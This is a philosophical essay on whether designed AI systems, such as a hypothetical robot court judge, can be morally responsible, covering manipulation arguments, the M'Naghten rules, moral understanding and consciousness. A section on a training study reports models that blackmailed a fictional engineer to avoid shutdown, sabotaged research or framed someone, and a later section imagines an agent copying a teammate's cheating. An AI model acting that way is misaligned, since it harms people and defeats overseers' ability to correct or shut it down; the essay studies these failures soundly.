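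Hakli and Mäkelä accept that genes and upbringing may determine a person's character, but think the kind of determination matters. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years he grows uneasy, rejects almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. He was able to give up the values his upbringing had given him.

But people do have some desires they cannot shed. Gudmunsen mentions our taste for sugar and salt and our responses to danger and to newborn babies, all of which come from evolution. Since Hakli and Mäkelä say that compulsion need not come from an agent, these desires seem to be compelled too. A father who runs into a burning house for his baby would then not be fully responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that only some human actions are rooted in such desires, while everything a robot does goes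 back to its installed goal. But then humans and robots differ only in degree, and for some robots the difference may be small.

A second reply is that developers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so perhaps no programmer told the court's agent that illness excuses delay. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that learning needs an objective, such as a reward function, which scores a system's behaviour so that it can learn to score higher. They count this function as a pro-attitude that the makers chose. That is plausible for a robot that keeps pursuing the reward while it works, but less so for a language model, because developers use the reward to adjust the model during training and a court would run the finished model without it. The finished model may have aims that nobody intended, but this still does not satisfy Mele's condition, since an accidental value can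 be as hard to shed as a planned one.

The robot's ability to learn is a better reply to accounts that excuse an agent because of what a manipulator intended. De Marco and Cyr (2024) describe several in *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2*. On Robyn Repko Waller's account, someone deserves less blame for an act if another agent intended it and brought it about by intervening. Developers who never foresaw a ruling did not intend it, so this account would not excuse the robot because of them. But such accounts have trouble with bungled manipulation. If the psychologists had made a mistake and Sally had killed someone they had never heard of, we would probably still want to excuse her.

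Third, a robot might revise its values as the soldier's son did. If it could revise all of them, Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would no longer apply to it, because it would have no unsheddable values. They doubt that robots could change their basic goals, but they grant at the outset that a robot could adopt whichever values it finds best supported by reasons, and such a robot should also be able to drop the others. They could reply that the installed goal would still guide the robot's reflection, but the soldier's son also had to start from values he already had. Revision does not help against the zygote argument, because Ernie can change his mind too and Diana could have foreseen every change.

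### Accepting that designed agents are responsible

Compatibilists can also deny that design excuses anyone. Frankfurt sees "no paradox" in a manipulator creating a morally free agent. This reply works against Pereboom's argument, the zygote argument, and Hakli and Mäkelä's argument. But it also commits Frankfurt to holding the brainwashed Beth and Sally responsible, which many people find hard to believe.

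Fischer avoids this result by distinguishing the cases. On his account, Plum's selfish reasoning in Case 1 is not his own, because the neuroscientists imposed it on an adult who already reasoned in another way. In Case 2 it is his own, and so is Ernie's. Gudmunsen reports that Mele, too, thinks compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore cannot rely on Mele for the claim that design by itself removes responsibility. They also need to claim that robots, unlike Ernie, act on values they cannot shed.

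Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. He starts from Case 4, where he thinks an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. If neighbouring cases do not differ, she should be equally undecided about Case 1. Kearns (2011) presents a dilemma in *Aborting the zygote argument*. If Diana's manipulation is what removes Ernie's responsibility, then Ernie differs from ordinary people and the second premise is false. If it is not, the manipulation adds nothing to the argument, and critics of compatibilism should be able to make their point without it.

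A more limited form of responsibility may be easier for designed agents to have. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) compare a human taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Each runs over a man lying in the street because stopping would reduce profits and nobody is watching. They argue that both are blameworthy in the sense that disapproval is fitting, because the act expresses a lack of good will. That judgement depends on why the taxi didn't stop, not on who set its priorities. But they distinguish being blameworthy in this sense from deserving punishment or having to justify oneself, so a robot judge could be blameworthy without being answerable to the tenant.

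### Gudmunsen's test

To excuse Ernie without excusing everyone else, Gudmunsen adapts an idea from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. The "causal source" of an action is the factor most strongly and dependably connected with it when other things vary. If you travel home, the source is normally your decision to go, even though a flat tyre could have stopped you. In Ernie's case, Diana's plan predicts what he does better than his own decision does. Gudmunsen concludes that an agent is not autonomous in an action if its causal source is something another agent did, whether or not that other agent intended the result.

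Most people pass this test because their parents and teachers are the source of only some of their actions. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth might fail. Gudmunsen thinks all existing designed systems fail, including those built with ordinary machine learning. A robot could pass if its character evolved in an artificial environment, as long as the designers' choices did not control the outcome. Purely random design might also work in principle, but Gudmunsen doubts it would produce a coherent agent.

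In De Marco and Cyr's survey, a character named Natalie undergoes the same change as Sally, but because of an electromagnetic storm. Gudmunsen accepts that such an agent can still be autonomous, since no other agent caused the change. The test therefore has the odd consequence that a robot that got harsh values from a hardware fault might be responsible for a harsh ruling, even though it would not be if its makers had chosen those values.

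It is also unclear what the test implies about a trained judge. Hannah Tierney and David Glick describe a mafia boss who hires an assassin. The boss's decision makes the murder more certain, because he would hire someone else if the first attempt failed. The assassin's decisions control the details, such as the day and the method. Neither has the stronger connection to the murder in every respect, so Deery and Nahmias's account seems to make neither the source. A company and its model could be in a similar position. The company's choices may explain why the model is strict about deadlines in general, while the model's assessment of the hospital letter explains why this tenant got an extension.

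In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) compares design with covert manipulation but allows that a sufficiently abstract design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible on all mainstream theories, although agents that meet some theories' conditions would be much harder to build.

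### One company and every copy of a judge

Human judges are also shaped by training and selection. Law schools teach them how to reason, senior colleagues correct them, and those who appoint them may prefer a certain temperament. But appointing a judge for her values doesn't give her those values, and usually no single teacher's choices explain most of her later rulings. A company that trains a robot judge has much more influence over its character.

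The company also sets the character of every copy. Suppose it makes its model strict about missed deadlines. A strict human judge affects only the tenants who come before her, and a tenant in the next courtroom may get a more lenient judge. If every court uses the same model, a tenant who missed a deadline will probably lose wherever the landlord files the claim, and an appeal to another copy is unlikely to provide an independent second opinion. Having more copies gives the company more power over other people's cases, but it does not make any one copy less responsible, since each has the same history it would have had alone.

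The company may also keep that power after the judge starts work. Gideon Yaffe argues that manipulators typically monitor how their victim responds to reasons and are ready to intervene if the victim departs from their plan, which leaves fewer lives open to the victim than neutral causes would. A company does much the same if it reviews its robot judge's rulings and retrains the model whenever a ruling departs from company policy. A human judge's old teachers cannot do this once she is on the bench. The soldier's son could become a peace activist partly because nobody was waiting to change him back, whereas a company might treat a similar change in its robot judge as a fault to repair.

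A legislature could reduce this private power by choosing the values publicly and forbidding the company to change them on its own. Tenants would then at least know which values the judge held and could campaign to change them. But if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, the robot judge would be no more autonomous, because others would still have installed its values and it could not give them up.

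## Can a machine tell right from wrong?

Criminal courts have long had to decide whether a defendant could tell right from wrong, and the best-known test dates from 1843. In that year Daniel M'Naghten shot Edward Drummond, whom he mistook for the British prime minister, Robert Peel, and a jury acquitted him on the ground of insanity. The House of Lords then put questions to the judges, whose answers, known as the M'Naghten rules, still govern the insanity defence in English law. The defence applies if a disease of the mind so damaged the defendant's reason that he did not know "the nature and quality of the act", or did not know that it was wrong.

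The Court of Appeal case *R v Keal* (2022) shows what the rules require. Jonathan Keal attacked his parents and grandmother while deluded that the devil possessed him, and he apologised to his parents as he did it. Four psychiatrists agreed that he was psychotic and knew what he was physically doing, but they disagreed about whether he knew it was wrong. The trial judge told the jury that "wrong" meant against the law, a reading that goes back to *Regina v Windle* (1952), and the jury convicted him. According to Mental Health Law Online's summary, the appeal failed because the defence does not cover someone who knows that his act is wrong but believes he has no choice.

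The rules therefore require rather little of the defendant, who need not be able to explain why the act was wrong or care that it was. A language model would pass easily if it only had to state that stabbing a sleeping man is illegal. But the judges wrote the test for people. The law presumes that a defendant is sane until he proves otherwise, and so presumes that he also understands the other things adults ordinarily understand about harming others. There are no grounds for presuming this of software, so a correct answer from a machine is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a defendant. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code has a broader test, based on whether the defendant could *appreciate* the criminality of his conduct. The word "appreciate" suggests more than the ability to label the conduct correctly.

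### Right answers, reasons and understanding

Suppose a court ought to extend the deadline for a tenant who filed two days late because she was in hospital. A machine that grants every extension will give the right answer in her case. A machine that grants hers because of the hospital's letter, and would have refused without it, gives the right answer and also responds to a reason for it. But it might still not understand that the hospital stay excuses her lateness because she was too ill to file, and it is unfair to take someone's home for failing to do what she could not do.

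A new court clerk can be in the same position as this second machine. He has a senior colleague's list of acceptable excuses, which includes "in hospital", and may process applications correctly for months. The gap in his understanding shows when a tenant offers an excuse that the list leaves out, or one that matches the list but is not a valid excuse.

### Moral concepts

A machine needs some moral concepts to understand moral reasons or respond to them. Semler says that having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, but suggests that this may require more than attaching words to familiar examples. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Likewise, a machine that can recognise a landlord's lie to a tenant as unfair should be able to do the same for a tenant's lie to a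 landlord.

Semler also thinks that having moral concepts plausibly involves telling moral rules from conventional ones. A conventional rule holds because an authority or a custom established it. For example, a rule that gives tenants fourteen days to file a defence could have given them twenty-one, and filing on the sixteenth day would then be allowed. Moral rules do not depend on anyone's permission. A landlord who forged a tenant's signature would be acting wrongly even if the courts accepted forgeries. One way to test for the distinction is therefore to ask whether an act would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it.

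Real cases often mix convention and morality. The length of a deadline is a convention, but once other tenants have gone to some trouble to meet it, waiving it for one person raises a question of fairness. A machine that could only classify rules as either conventional or moral would miss this.

Semler does not claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts, only that nothing rules out a machine that does.

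### Responding to moral reasons

Fischer and Ravizza made responsiveness to reasons a condition of moral responsibility. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts: being sensitive to morally relevant features, recognizing those features as reasons, and controlling the decision in light of them.

In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He is sensitive to the moral features of the choice if he notices that someone would be hurt. He recognises a moral reason if he counts the injury against taking the short route. He has control if that reason can change which route he takes, and if he would choose differently if the facts were different.

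It is possible to have one of these abilities without the others. A person may know that causing pain is a reason against an act but read faces too badly to notice when someone is in pain. A court's machine would have the same trouble if it could not read a handwritten hospital letter. It might also read the letter, mention the hospital stay in its summary of the facts, and give it no weight. Or it might write that the stay was a good excuse but refuse the extension anyway, because its instructions rewarded it for closing cases.

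The M'Naghten judges drew a related distinction between mistakes of fact and mistakes about right and wrong. They said that a man who kills under the delusion that he is defending his life should escape punishment, because self-defence would have excused him if the danger had been real. A man who kills to avenge an imagined injury to his reputation should be punished, because revenge would be no excuse even if the injury were real. A machine that misreads the date on which the tenant left hospital makes a mistake of fact, which a better scanner might correct. A better scanner would not correct a machine that reads the date accurately but treats illness as irrelevant, because that mistake is about right and wrong.

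Gudmunsen accepts that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, but argues that many such systems would rely on moral deference, taking their moral judgements from someone else, and so would not be responsible for what they did. The clerk with the list is deferring too. Most of us do so at times, and it can be sensible when the other person knows better, but it does not replace understanding for oneself why something is right or wrong.

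### Hills's six abilities

Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's account of what "seeing the point" involves. A student may know from a teacher she trusts that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. To understand why it is wrong, she must also grasp how the reason supports the conclusion. Hills explains this grasp as a set of six abilities.

In the tenant's case, let *p* be the claim that the court should extend her deadline. Let *q* be the reason, that she was too ill to file in time and that it is unfair to lose a home for failing to do what one could not do. A machine that understood why *p* is true could do the following:

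1. Follow someone else's explanation of *p*. When the tenant's lawyer argues *q*, the machine can tell that "the deadline was printed in bold" does not answer the argument and that "she filed other papers from her bed" might.
2. Explain *p* in its own words. It can write a paragraph that the tenant would follow, without borrowing the lawyer's phrases.
3. Conclude *p* from *q*. Given the reason and no hint of the outcome, it works out that she should have the extension.
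4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. Another tenant missed the deadline because a flood cut off her village, and the machine sees that this excuses her too, although nobody was ill.
5. Supply *q* when given *p*. Told only that the court granted the extension, it picks out her inability to file, and not her age or her record of paying on time.
6. Supply the reason for a similar conclusion. Told that the court also extended the deadline for a man whose lawyer died that week, it finds what his case has in common with hers.

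A language model might do much of this by recombining what it has read, since legal writing includes many cases about litigants who fell ill. The fourth and sixth abilities are better evidence of understanding, if the test uses unfamiliar cases and includes some in which the obvious feature is misleading. For example, a tenant who booked cosmetic surgery for the day of the deadline was also in hospital, but she could have filed a week earlier. If a model excuses her and its answer doesn't address that week, it is probably reacting to the word "hospital".

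Hills values moral understanding because a person who has it need not rely on what others tell her. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* objects that grasping reasons is not enough to explain this independence. The objection has some force for machines, because a system could have all six abilities and still drop a sound conclusion whenever a party to the case pushed back hard enough.

Sliwa raises a different difficulty in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), arguing that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. On this view, Hills puts too much weight on being able to explain moral judgments. A judge may see that a ruling would be unfair before she can say why, and it would be odd to say she understands nothing. Sliwa also thinks Hills leaves out the role of personal experience in understanding, though this doesn't settle whether experience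 is necessary.

Hills's test may therefore miss understanding that people cannot put into words. Language models are more likely to pass it without understanding, because they can produce excellent explanations of almost anything. A court has its own reason to require Hills's second ability, since it owes the losing side an explanation, but it should not treat a fluent explanation as proof of the other abilities.

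### Can anyone write morality down?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines could never exercise moral judgement. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but their argument would apply equally to a robot judge. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) gives it this form:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
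2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his colleagues focus mostly on the second premise. They draw on John McDowell, who thought that applying any moral code mechanically, however carefully it was written, would sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all. Even philosophers who trust principles often accept that applying them takes judgement.

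The tenant's case shows why the premise is plausible. A rule that extends the deadline for anyone who was in hospital would also cover a woman who had booked cosmetic surgery. Adding "unless she planned the stay" would deny the extension to someone whose planned operation went wrong and kept her in bed for a month. An exception for complications would then need its own exception for people who had already decided not to file. A sensible judge handles all these cases without such a list.

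Critics have mostly attacked the first premise. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that it relies on an outdated picture of AI, in which programmers write down every rule. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, learnt patterns from data and from trial and error. A chess program can similarly become sensitive to how safe its king is without anyone defining king safety for every position. The essay suggests that much human moral judgement works like this too. For example, we recoil at the thought of someone abusing a puppy, and we don't need to consult a principle first. Semler adds that the difficulty of codifying morality is a problem with how engineers build machines, so it is not an objection to every possible machine.

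A defender of the argument could reply that a trained network is still a program, so if it judged well, its engineers would have codified morality. But McDowell was talking about principles that a person could state and apply. The billions of numbers inside a language model are not a moral code in that sense, and neither are the connections in a judge's brain. If "codifiable" also covers those numbers, the second premise loses its support.

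The appeal to learning therefore refutes at least this form of the claim that machines *cannot* exercise moral judgement, but it does not show that any machine does. The Gradient describes a proposal to train vehicles on recorded crashes, in which people score how morally correct each possible action is. A network trained this way learns to agree with the scorers even where they are wrong, which may be no better than the clerk's deference to his senior colleague.

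### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and his colleagues also argue that even if machines made decisions as good as ours, they could not make them for the right reasons. On the accounts they consider, an agent acts for a reason only if it takes something to count in favour of the act, or at least holds it in mind as important, and they deny that machines have such attitudes. They compare an autonomous weapon with a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but cannot appreciate the moral reasons for sparing everyone else. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to war, even if he never broke a rule.

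Purves and his colleagues allow that a large enough difference in error rates between humans and machines could outweigh this objection. Philosophical Disquisitions compares an imagined human soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the battlefield, with a machine that picks the wrong one 5% of the time.

Behdadi and Munthe reply that the argument may assume what it needs to prove. If beliefs and desires are dispositions, or standing tendencies to respond in certain ways, a machine with the right tendencies could have reasons of its own. To rule this out, Purves and his colleagues would need to show that such tendencies are not enough.

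*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) points out that soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either, and that some act from hatred or revenge. It argues that, if reasons for acting are what matters, a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that has no reasons at all, but less so for language models, which learn from human writing and can produce our bad reasons as readily as our good ones.

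### Psychopathy, autism and empathy

The sociopathic soldier may not understand that killing civilians is wrong, or he may understand and not care. Philosophers have discussed psychopathy and autism at length to try to work out how far moral competence depends on empathy, and Semler reviews the main positions.

Kennett argued that empathy cannot be necessary for moral agency, because autistic people lack it and yet deliberate and judge morally. Aaltola replied by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. On the account that Aaltola uses, autistic people have high affective and low cognitive empathy, and psychopaths have the reverse. These are broad generalisations about varied groups, but if they are roughly right, they suggest that affective empathy is what matters, since autistic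 people are morally competent and psychopaths seem not to be.

Semler offers two other explanations of psychopathy. Psychopaths may understand moral concepts and apply them correctly but choose to ignore them or lack the motivation to act on them, in which case they are moral agents, but bad ones. Or they may fall short as moral agents because they govern their own behaviour poorly, for example by failing to adjust it to reasons of any kind, rather than because they don't share other people's feelings.

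These explanations have different consequences for machines. If psychopaths understand morality but are unmoved by it, then a being can tell right from wrong without affective empathy, and the concern with a machine should be how it is disposed to act. If psychopaths instead govern themselves poorly, a machine need not have the same problem. A machine without feelings would be unable to tell right from wrong only if affective empathy is part of moral understanding. Human cases are unlikely to settle the matter, because psychopaths are conscious and have feelings of their own. Semler concedes that nobody has observed a being that reasons about others' feelings but is entirely unable to share them.

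English courts apply the insanity defence without settling this question. In *Windle*, Lord Goddard said that a man who knows his act is against the law is responsible, whatever his defect of reason. On that test, a psychopath who knows that murder is a crime cannot use the insanity defence, even if the victim's fear means nothing to him.

### Teaching a model why

Researchers cannot observe a language model's understanding directly, but they can compare the effects of training it on right answers with the effects of training it on reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for Claude, Anthropic's language model.

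The researchers started from a known fault in some models, which had blackmailed people in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model has the goal of serving American interests, and emails reveal that a man called Kyle plans to wipe it and is having an affair. In a typical blackmailing response, the model acknowledged that using the affair might count as blackmail, called the matter an ethical grey area, and went ahead because a wiped model could no longer serve its goal. Its reasoning included the morally relevant feature but gave it too little weight.

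The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each version misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rates. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training examples | Approximate size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional examples | none | 22% |
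| An AI declining similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI declining them and reasoning about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right choice made surprisingly little difference, but examples that also gave good reasons for the choice made much more. The most interesting result came from examples in which a human user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, because in the tests the model itself had to act. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and when the researchers skipped this step, the rate of wrong choices rose to 19%.

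Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvement extended beyond these scenarios. Training on close copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, but the model trained on advice did better on an older version of such an audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

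Carrying a lesson from advice to action looks like Hills's fourth ability, drawing the right conclusion in a new case. The researchers suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, but they say they do not fully understand why their methods succeed. Another possibility is that the training strengthened a character, so that the model behaved well because that is how Claude behaves. Some of the researchers' results fit this explanation. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the reasons against sabotage are the same whatever the AI is called. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

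Because the model is sensitive to wording, a good score under one description is poor evidence of how it would score under another. This does not show that the model understands nothing, since people also behave better in some roles than in others. A court could apply the same check by giving its machine a different name and role and seeing whether the tenant still got her extension.

The reasoning in these examples was the explanation the model gave to the user, with its separate private reasoning switched off. The experiment shows that training on better explanations led to better behaviour, but it does not show that the reasons the model stated caused its later good behaviour. The researchers add that even a rate of zero would cover only the situations they tested.

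### When a teammate cheats

A machine's good behaviour might also depend on the other agents it works with. For example, a language-model agent that rarely cheats when it works alone might start to cheat on a shared task after it sees a teammate's cheat accepted.

A charitable explanation is that the agent took the rule against cheating to be a convention, and concluded from its teammate's success that the rule did not apply there. That explanation would be hard to defend if the agent also started to cheat after seeing its teammate's cheat rejected, because it would then be copying its teammate whether or not anyone approved. That would be a failure of reasons-responsiveness, since a teammate's cheating is no reason to think that cheating is right.

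An agent that copies a teammate's cheating may still be able to tell right from wrong. People copy their colleagues' dishonesty too, often knowing that it is dishonest. An experimenter could test this by asking the agent to judge the same cheat when a stranger commits it, before and after the agent has seen a teammate do it. If its verdict stayed the same while its conduct changed, it would resemble a defendant who knew that his act was wrong and did it anyway. If its verdict changed too, the teammate's example would have altered its judgement as well as its behaviour, which would be worse in a judge.

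## Must a moral agent be conscious?

A robot could pass every test of moral understanding and still have no experiences. Suppose the court's language-model agent extends the tenant's deadline because she was too ill to file, and handles unfamiliar excuses just as sensibly. It can describe a night on a hospital ward because it was trained on patients' accounts, but it has never felt pain or worried about losing a home. Some philosophers think this lack of experiences means it can't be a moral agent. Others think it makes no difference, and a few think a moral agent doesn't need a mind.

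Philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent needs phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences. Semler distinguishes this from access consciousness, which a mental state has if its content is available for reasoning, memory and other mental work. Semler accepts that moral agents need access consciousness. A judge who had read the hospital's letter but could not use its content when thinking about the case could hardly act on it.

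### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend the least demanding position, which they call "mind-less morality". It rests on three outward features they require of an agent: interactivity, autonomy (changing state without a stimulus) and adaptability (changing its own rules). A script that compares a filing date with a deadline is only interactive, but a program that also reviews its past rulings overnight and adjusts how much weight it gives to medical letters seems to have all three features.

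Whether a program that rules on cases really adapts depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A lawyer who sees only the papers going in and the rulings coming out will notice that the program treats medical letters differently than it did last year, so at this level it adapts. An engineer who reads the code may see one fixed learning procedure running on new data, so at this level the rules never change. On Floridi and Sanders's account, the program can be an agent at the lawyer's level but not at the engineer's.

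Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold, a limit on the features that the observer can see. An agent is good if all its actions respect the limit and evil if any action breaks it. They think this is especially informative for software, where the features are often numbers. For example, a court might set the limit at fourteen days' notice before an eviction. A machine that always gave at least fourteen days would be good, and one that once gave ten would be evil, regardless of what was happening inside it. The standard is easy to check but severe, since a human judge who gave ten days once in a thirty-year career would also be evil.

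Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this view but asks for more. He thinks a robot is a moral agent if the answer to each of three questions is yes:

- Is it significantly autonomous, in the engineer's sense that nobody else directly controls it?
- Is its behaviour intentional, meaning so complex that we can explain it only by crediting the robot with a disposition to do good or harm?
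- Is it in a position of responsibility, so that its behaviour makes sense only if we assume it has a duty to someone?

The first question excludes remote-controlled machines because their operators make the important decisions. Sullins's example of a robot that would pass all three is a nurse that cares for elderly patients and understands its part in the health system's responsibility for them. The robot might only appear to believe that it has a duty to its patients, but it would still pass if that apparent belief guided how it dealt with moral problems.

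Sullins wrote that nobody had yet offered a machine that would pass his test for moral agency. Today, a language-model agent that decided applications for extensions would come close. It would work without a human at the controls, we would naturally explain its rulings by what it was trying to do, and it would be hard to make sense of its job without assuming that it had duties to the parties. Its makers would still be responsible even if it passed. Sullins compares robots to guide dogs, since we praise both a guide dog and the people who trained it.

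### Does this change the subject?

Floridi and Sanders say that their moral agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. Critics complain that they have kept the term "moral agent" and given up most of what made it important. Brey suggests calling technologies "moral factors" when they affect whether people act well or badly. The term would cover a robot judge, but also a confusing court form that caused tenants to miss deadlines.

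In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) objects to Floridi and Sanders's distinction between accountability and responsibility. They hold that an agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source of the harm, and responsible only if it also had the relevant intentions. On their view, we can therefore identify something as a moral agent first and ask later whether it is responsible. Véliz replies that being a moral agent means being responsible for one's moral actions, so we cannot settle the first question without the second. She adds that a tornado also moves without human help, yet it is not a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders can answer that a tornado does not change its own rules. But a spam filter does, and few people would call it a moral agent in the ordinary sense.

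Another objection, from *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, uses their own idea of levels to contrast the user's view of a program with the designer's. If a program is controlled by a table of rules that it cannot modify, the designer can see this even when users cannot. The article concludes that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Otherwise, a company selling a robot judge could describe its product at whichever level made it look most independent.

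These objections succeed against anyone who uses the three criteria to show that a robot judge could answer for its rulings. They are weaker against the more modest aim of describing when software has gone wrong without first settling what a mind is. A court could use a threshold to decide when to withdraw a machine without having to call it evil. The objections apply more strongly to Sullins, who thinks robots that pass his test would have moral rights and responsibilities, because apparent beliefs seem a weak basis for either.

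### Why feeling might be necessary

Himma divides knowledge of right and wrong, one of the traditional conditions of moral agency, into four parts. The agent must understand moral concepts such as "permissible", grasp basic principles such as not harming people intentionally without good cause, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply principles correctly in clear cases. For example, an agent that grasps the rule against murder must be able to see that the rule forbids setting fire to a person.

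Himma thinks all of this, like free choice, requires consciousness. The claim is plausible for understanding, at least if we think of understanding as something we experience. It is less plausible for noticing relevant facts and applying rules to clear cases. Language models do both, at least outwardly, and it isn't obvious what experience would add.

Himma also argues that accountability requires consciousness, because praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. But whether blaming someone serves any purpose is a different question from whether she did wrong. If an accountant's fraud comes to light the day after her death, she can no longer feel ashamed, but we can still judge that she was to blame. Himma could reply that she was able to feel shame when she committed the fraud. He would then have to explain why that ability mattered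 at the time, without appealing to the usefulness of scolding her.

Véliz tries to supply one. Her argument starts from philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to us and behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, break promises and apologise without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks robots are partly like this, because they perform some of our tasks without feeling anything. She argues that neither zombies nor robots can be moral agents. If she is right, Moor's explicit ethical agents, which work out what to do in a wide range of moral situations, would need the consciousness that he reserved for full ethical agents.

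Véliz argues that an agent can respond to a reason only if it can feel moved by it. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it moves *for the reason the woman gave*, since it has never felt pain and so doesn't know what she is complaining about. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is likewise following an instruction. It doesn't know what aching arms feel like and cannot want to relieve them. Véliz says that a robot without feelings can have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their importance. People flinch when they imagine hurting somebody, and this helps to motivate them. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot motivate moral action.

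Véliz requires a moral agent to have some experience of pleasure and pain, but not to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by drawing on other pain they have felt.

She wrote in 2021 that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only programme it differently. But people now change a language model's answers by arguing with it, and a model that reads the hospital's letter may reverse a draft refusal. She can therefore no longer point to robots' rigid behaviour as a sign of what they lack. This doesn't refute her main claim, because she would deny that the model felt the force of the argument.

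*The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* discusses a case that might help her. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he sincerely believes he ought to turn Jim in. We give Huck credit, so he must have acted for good reasons and not just happened to do the right thing. Yet he would have rejected those reasons if anyone had stated them. A natural explanation is that he felt their force without believing in them. Another is that he noticed Jim's kindness and fear, and these may have changed what he was willing to do. That process might occur without any feeling, even if Huck did feel something.

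### Semler's robot

Semler asks us to imagine that engineers have hired philosophers to help build a moral agent. They can give the robot any ability except consciousness. Semler argues that the robot could have four capacities that moral agency requires.

A moral agent must be able to act. On the standard theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any sensation of wanting. If some beliefs and desires involve no experience, a being without experience could have them and act on them. Semler acknowledges that some theories tie desire to pleasure, but answers that pleasure is an effect of getting what we want, so it isn't the wanting itself.

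The second capacity is having moral concepts, and pain is the hardest case. Semler distinguishes first-personal and third-personal concepts of pain. I have a first-personal concept because I know how it feels to burn my hand. When I judge that a stranger is in pain, I use a third-personal concept. I don't feel his burn, but I know that he wants it to stop and that it will affect what he does. Semler's robot would have only the third-personal concept. It would therefore lack part of the concept of pain, but nobody has the whole of any concept. The robot would still know that pain is bad for those who feel it and that causing pain is generally wrong, and Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

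Raffaele Rodogno argues that this is not enough, because we grasp what "morally wrong" means partly through emotions such as guilt and indignation. He compares someone without them to a blind woman who uses a device to identify colours. She can draw many correct conclusions about red things but misses the links between colours and moods. Semler replies that the woman can learn these links from other people, and that it would be too strict to say she has no concept of red.

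The third capacity is responding to moral reasons. Human beings often notice pain by feeling sympathy, but someone can also tell us about it, and a robot could rely on such reports or on physical signs. Semler agrees with Véliz that we often feel the pull of a reason, but denies that we always do. Sometimes we decide coolly, or do what we think is right against our feelings, and nobody concludes that we were unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also mislead us. A judge who argued furiously with her own landlord that morning may need to set her anger aside before she can treat the landlord in court fairly.

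Finally, moral understanding, on Hills's account, involves six abilities to follow, give and apply explanations, none of which is defined in terms of experience. Semler also considers whether a being must have felt *something* to understand why harm matters. We often understand the importance of experiences we have never had, such as being a refugee. If Mel told a friend with severe depression that she understood it because she had once been sad, the friend might fairly object, and Mel would do better to listen than to extrapolate from her own case. We also think it wrong to hurt an octopus, though we can barely imagine how its suffering feels.

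These examples show that understanding doesn't require the same experience. But everyone in them is conscious and has experienced some kind of suffering, which is all Véliz requires, so they don't show that understanding is possible without any experience. Semler recognises this difficulty and calls her own argument partly speculative. She replies that anyone who thinks a little experience makes the difference must explain how a headache helps us understand betrayal or exile, and why detailed knowledge of those harms could not help in the same way.

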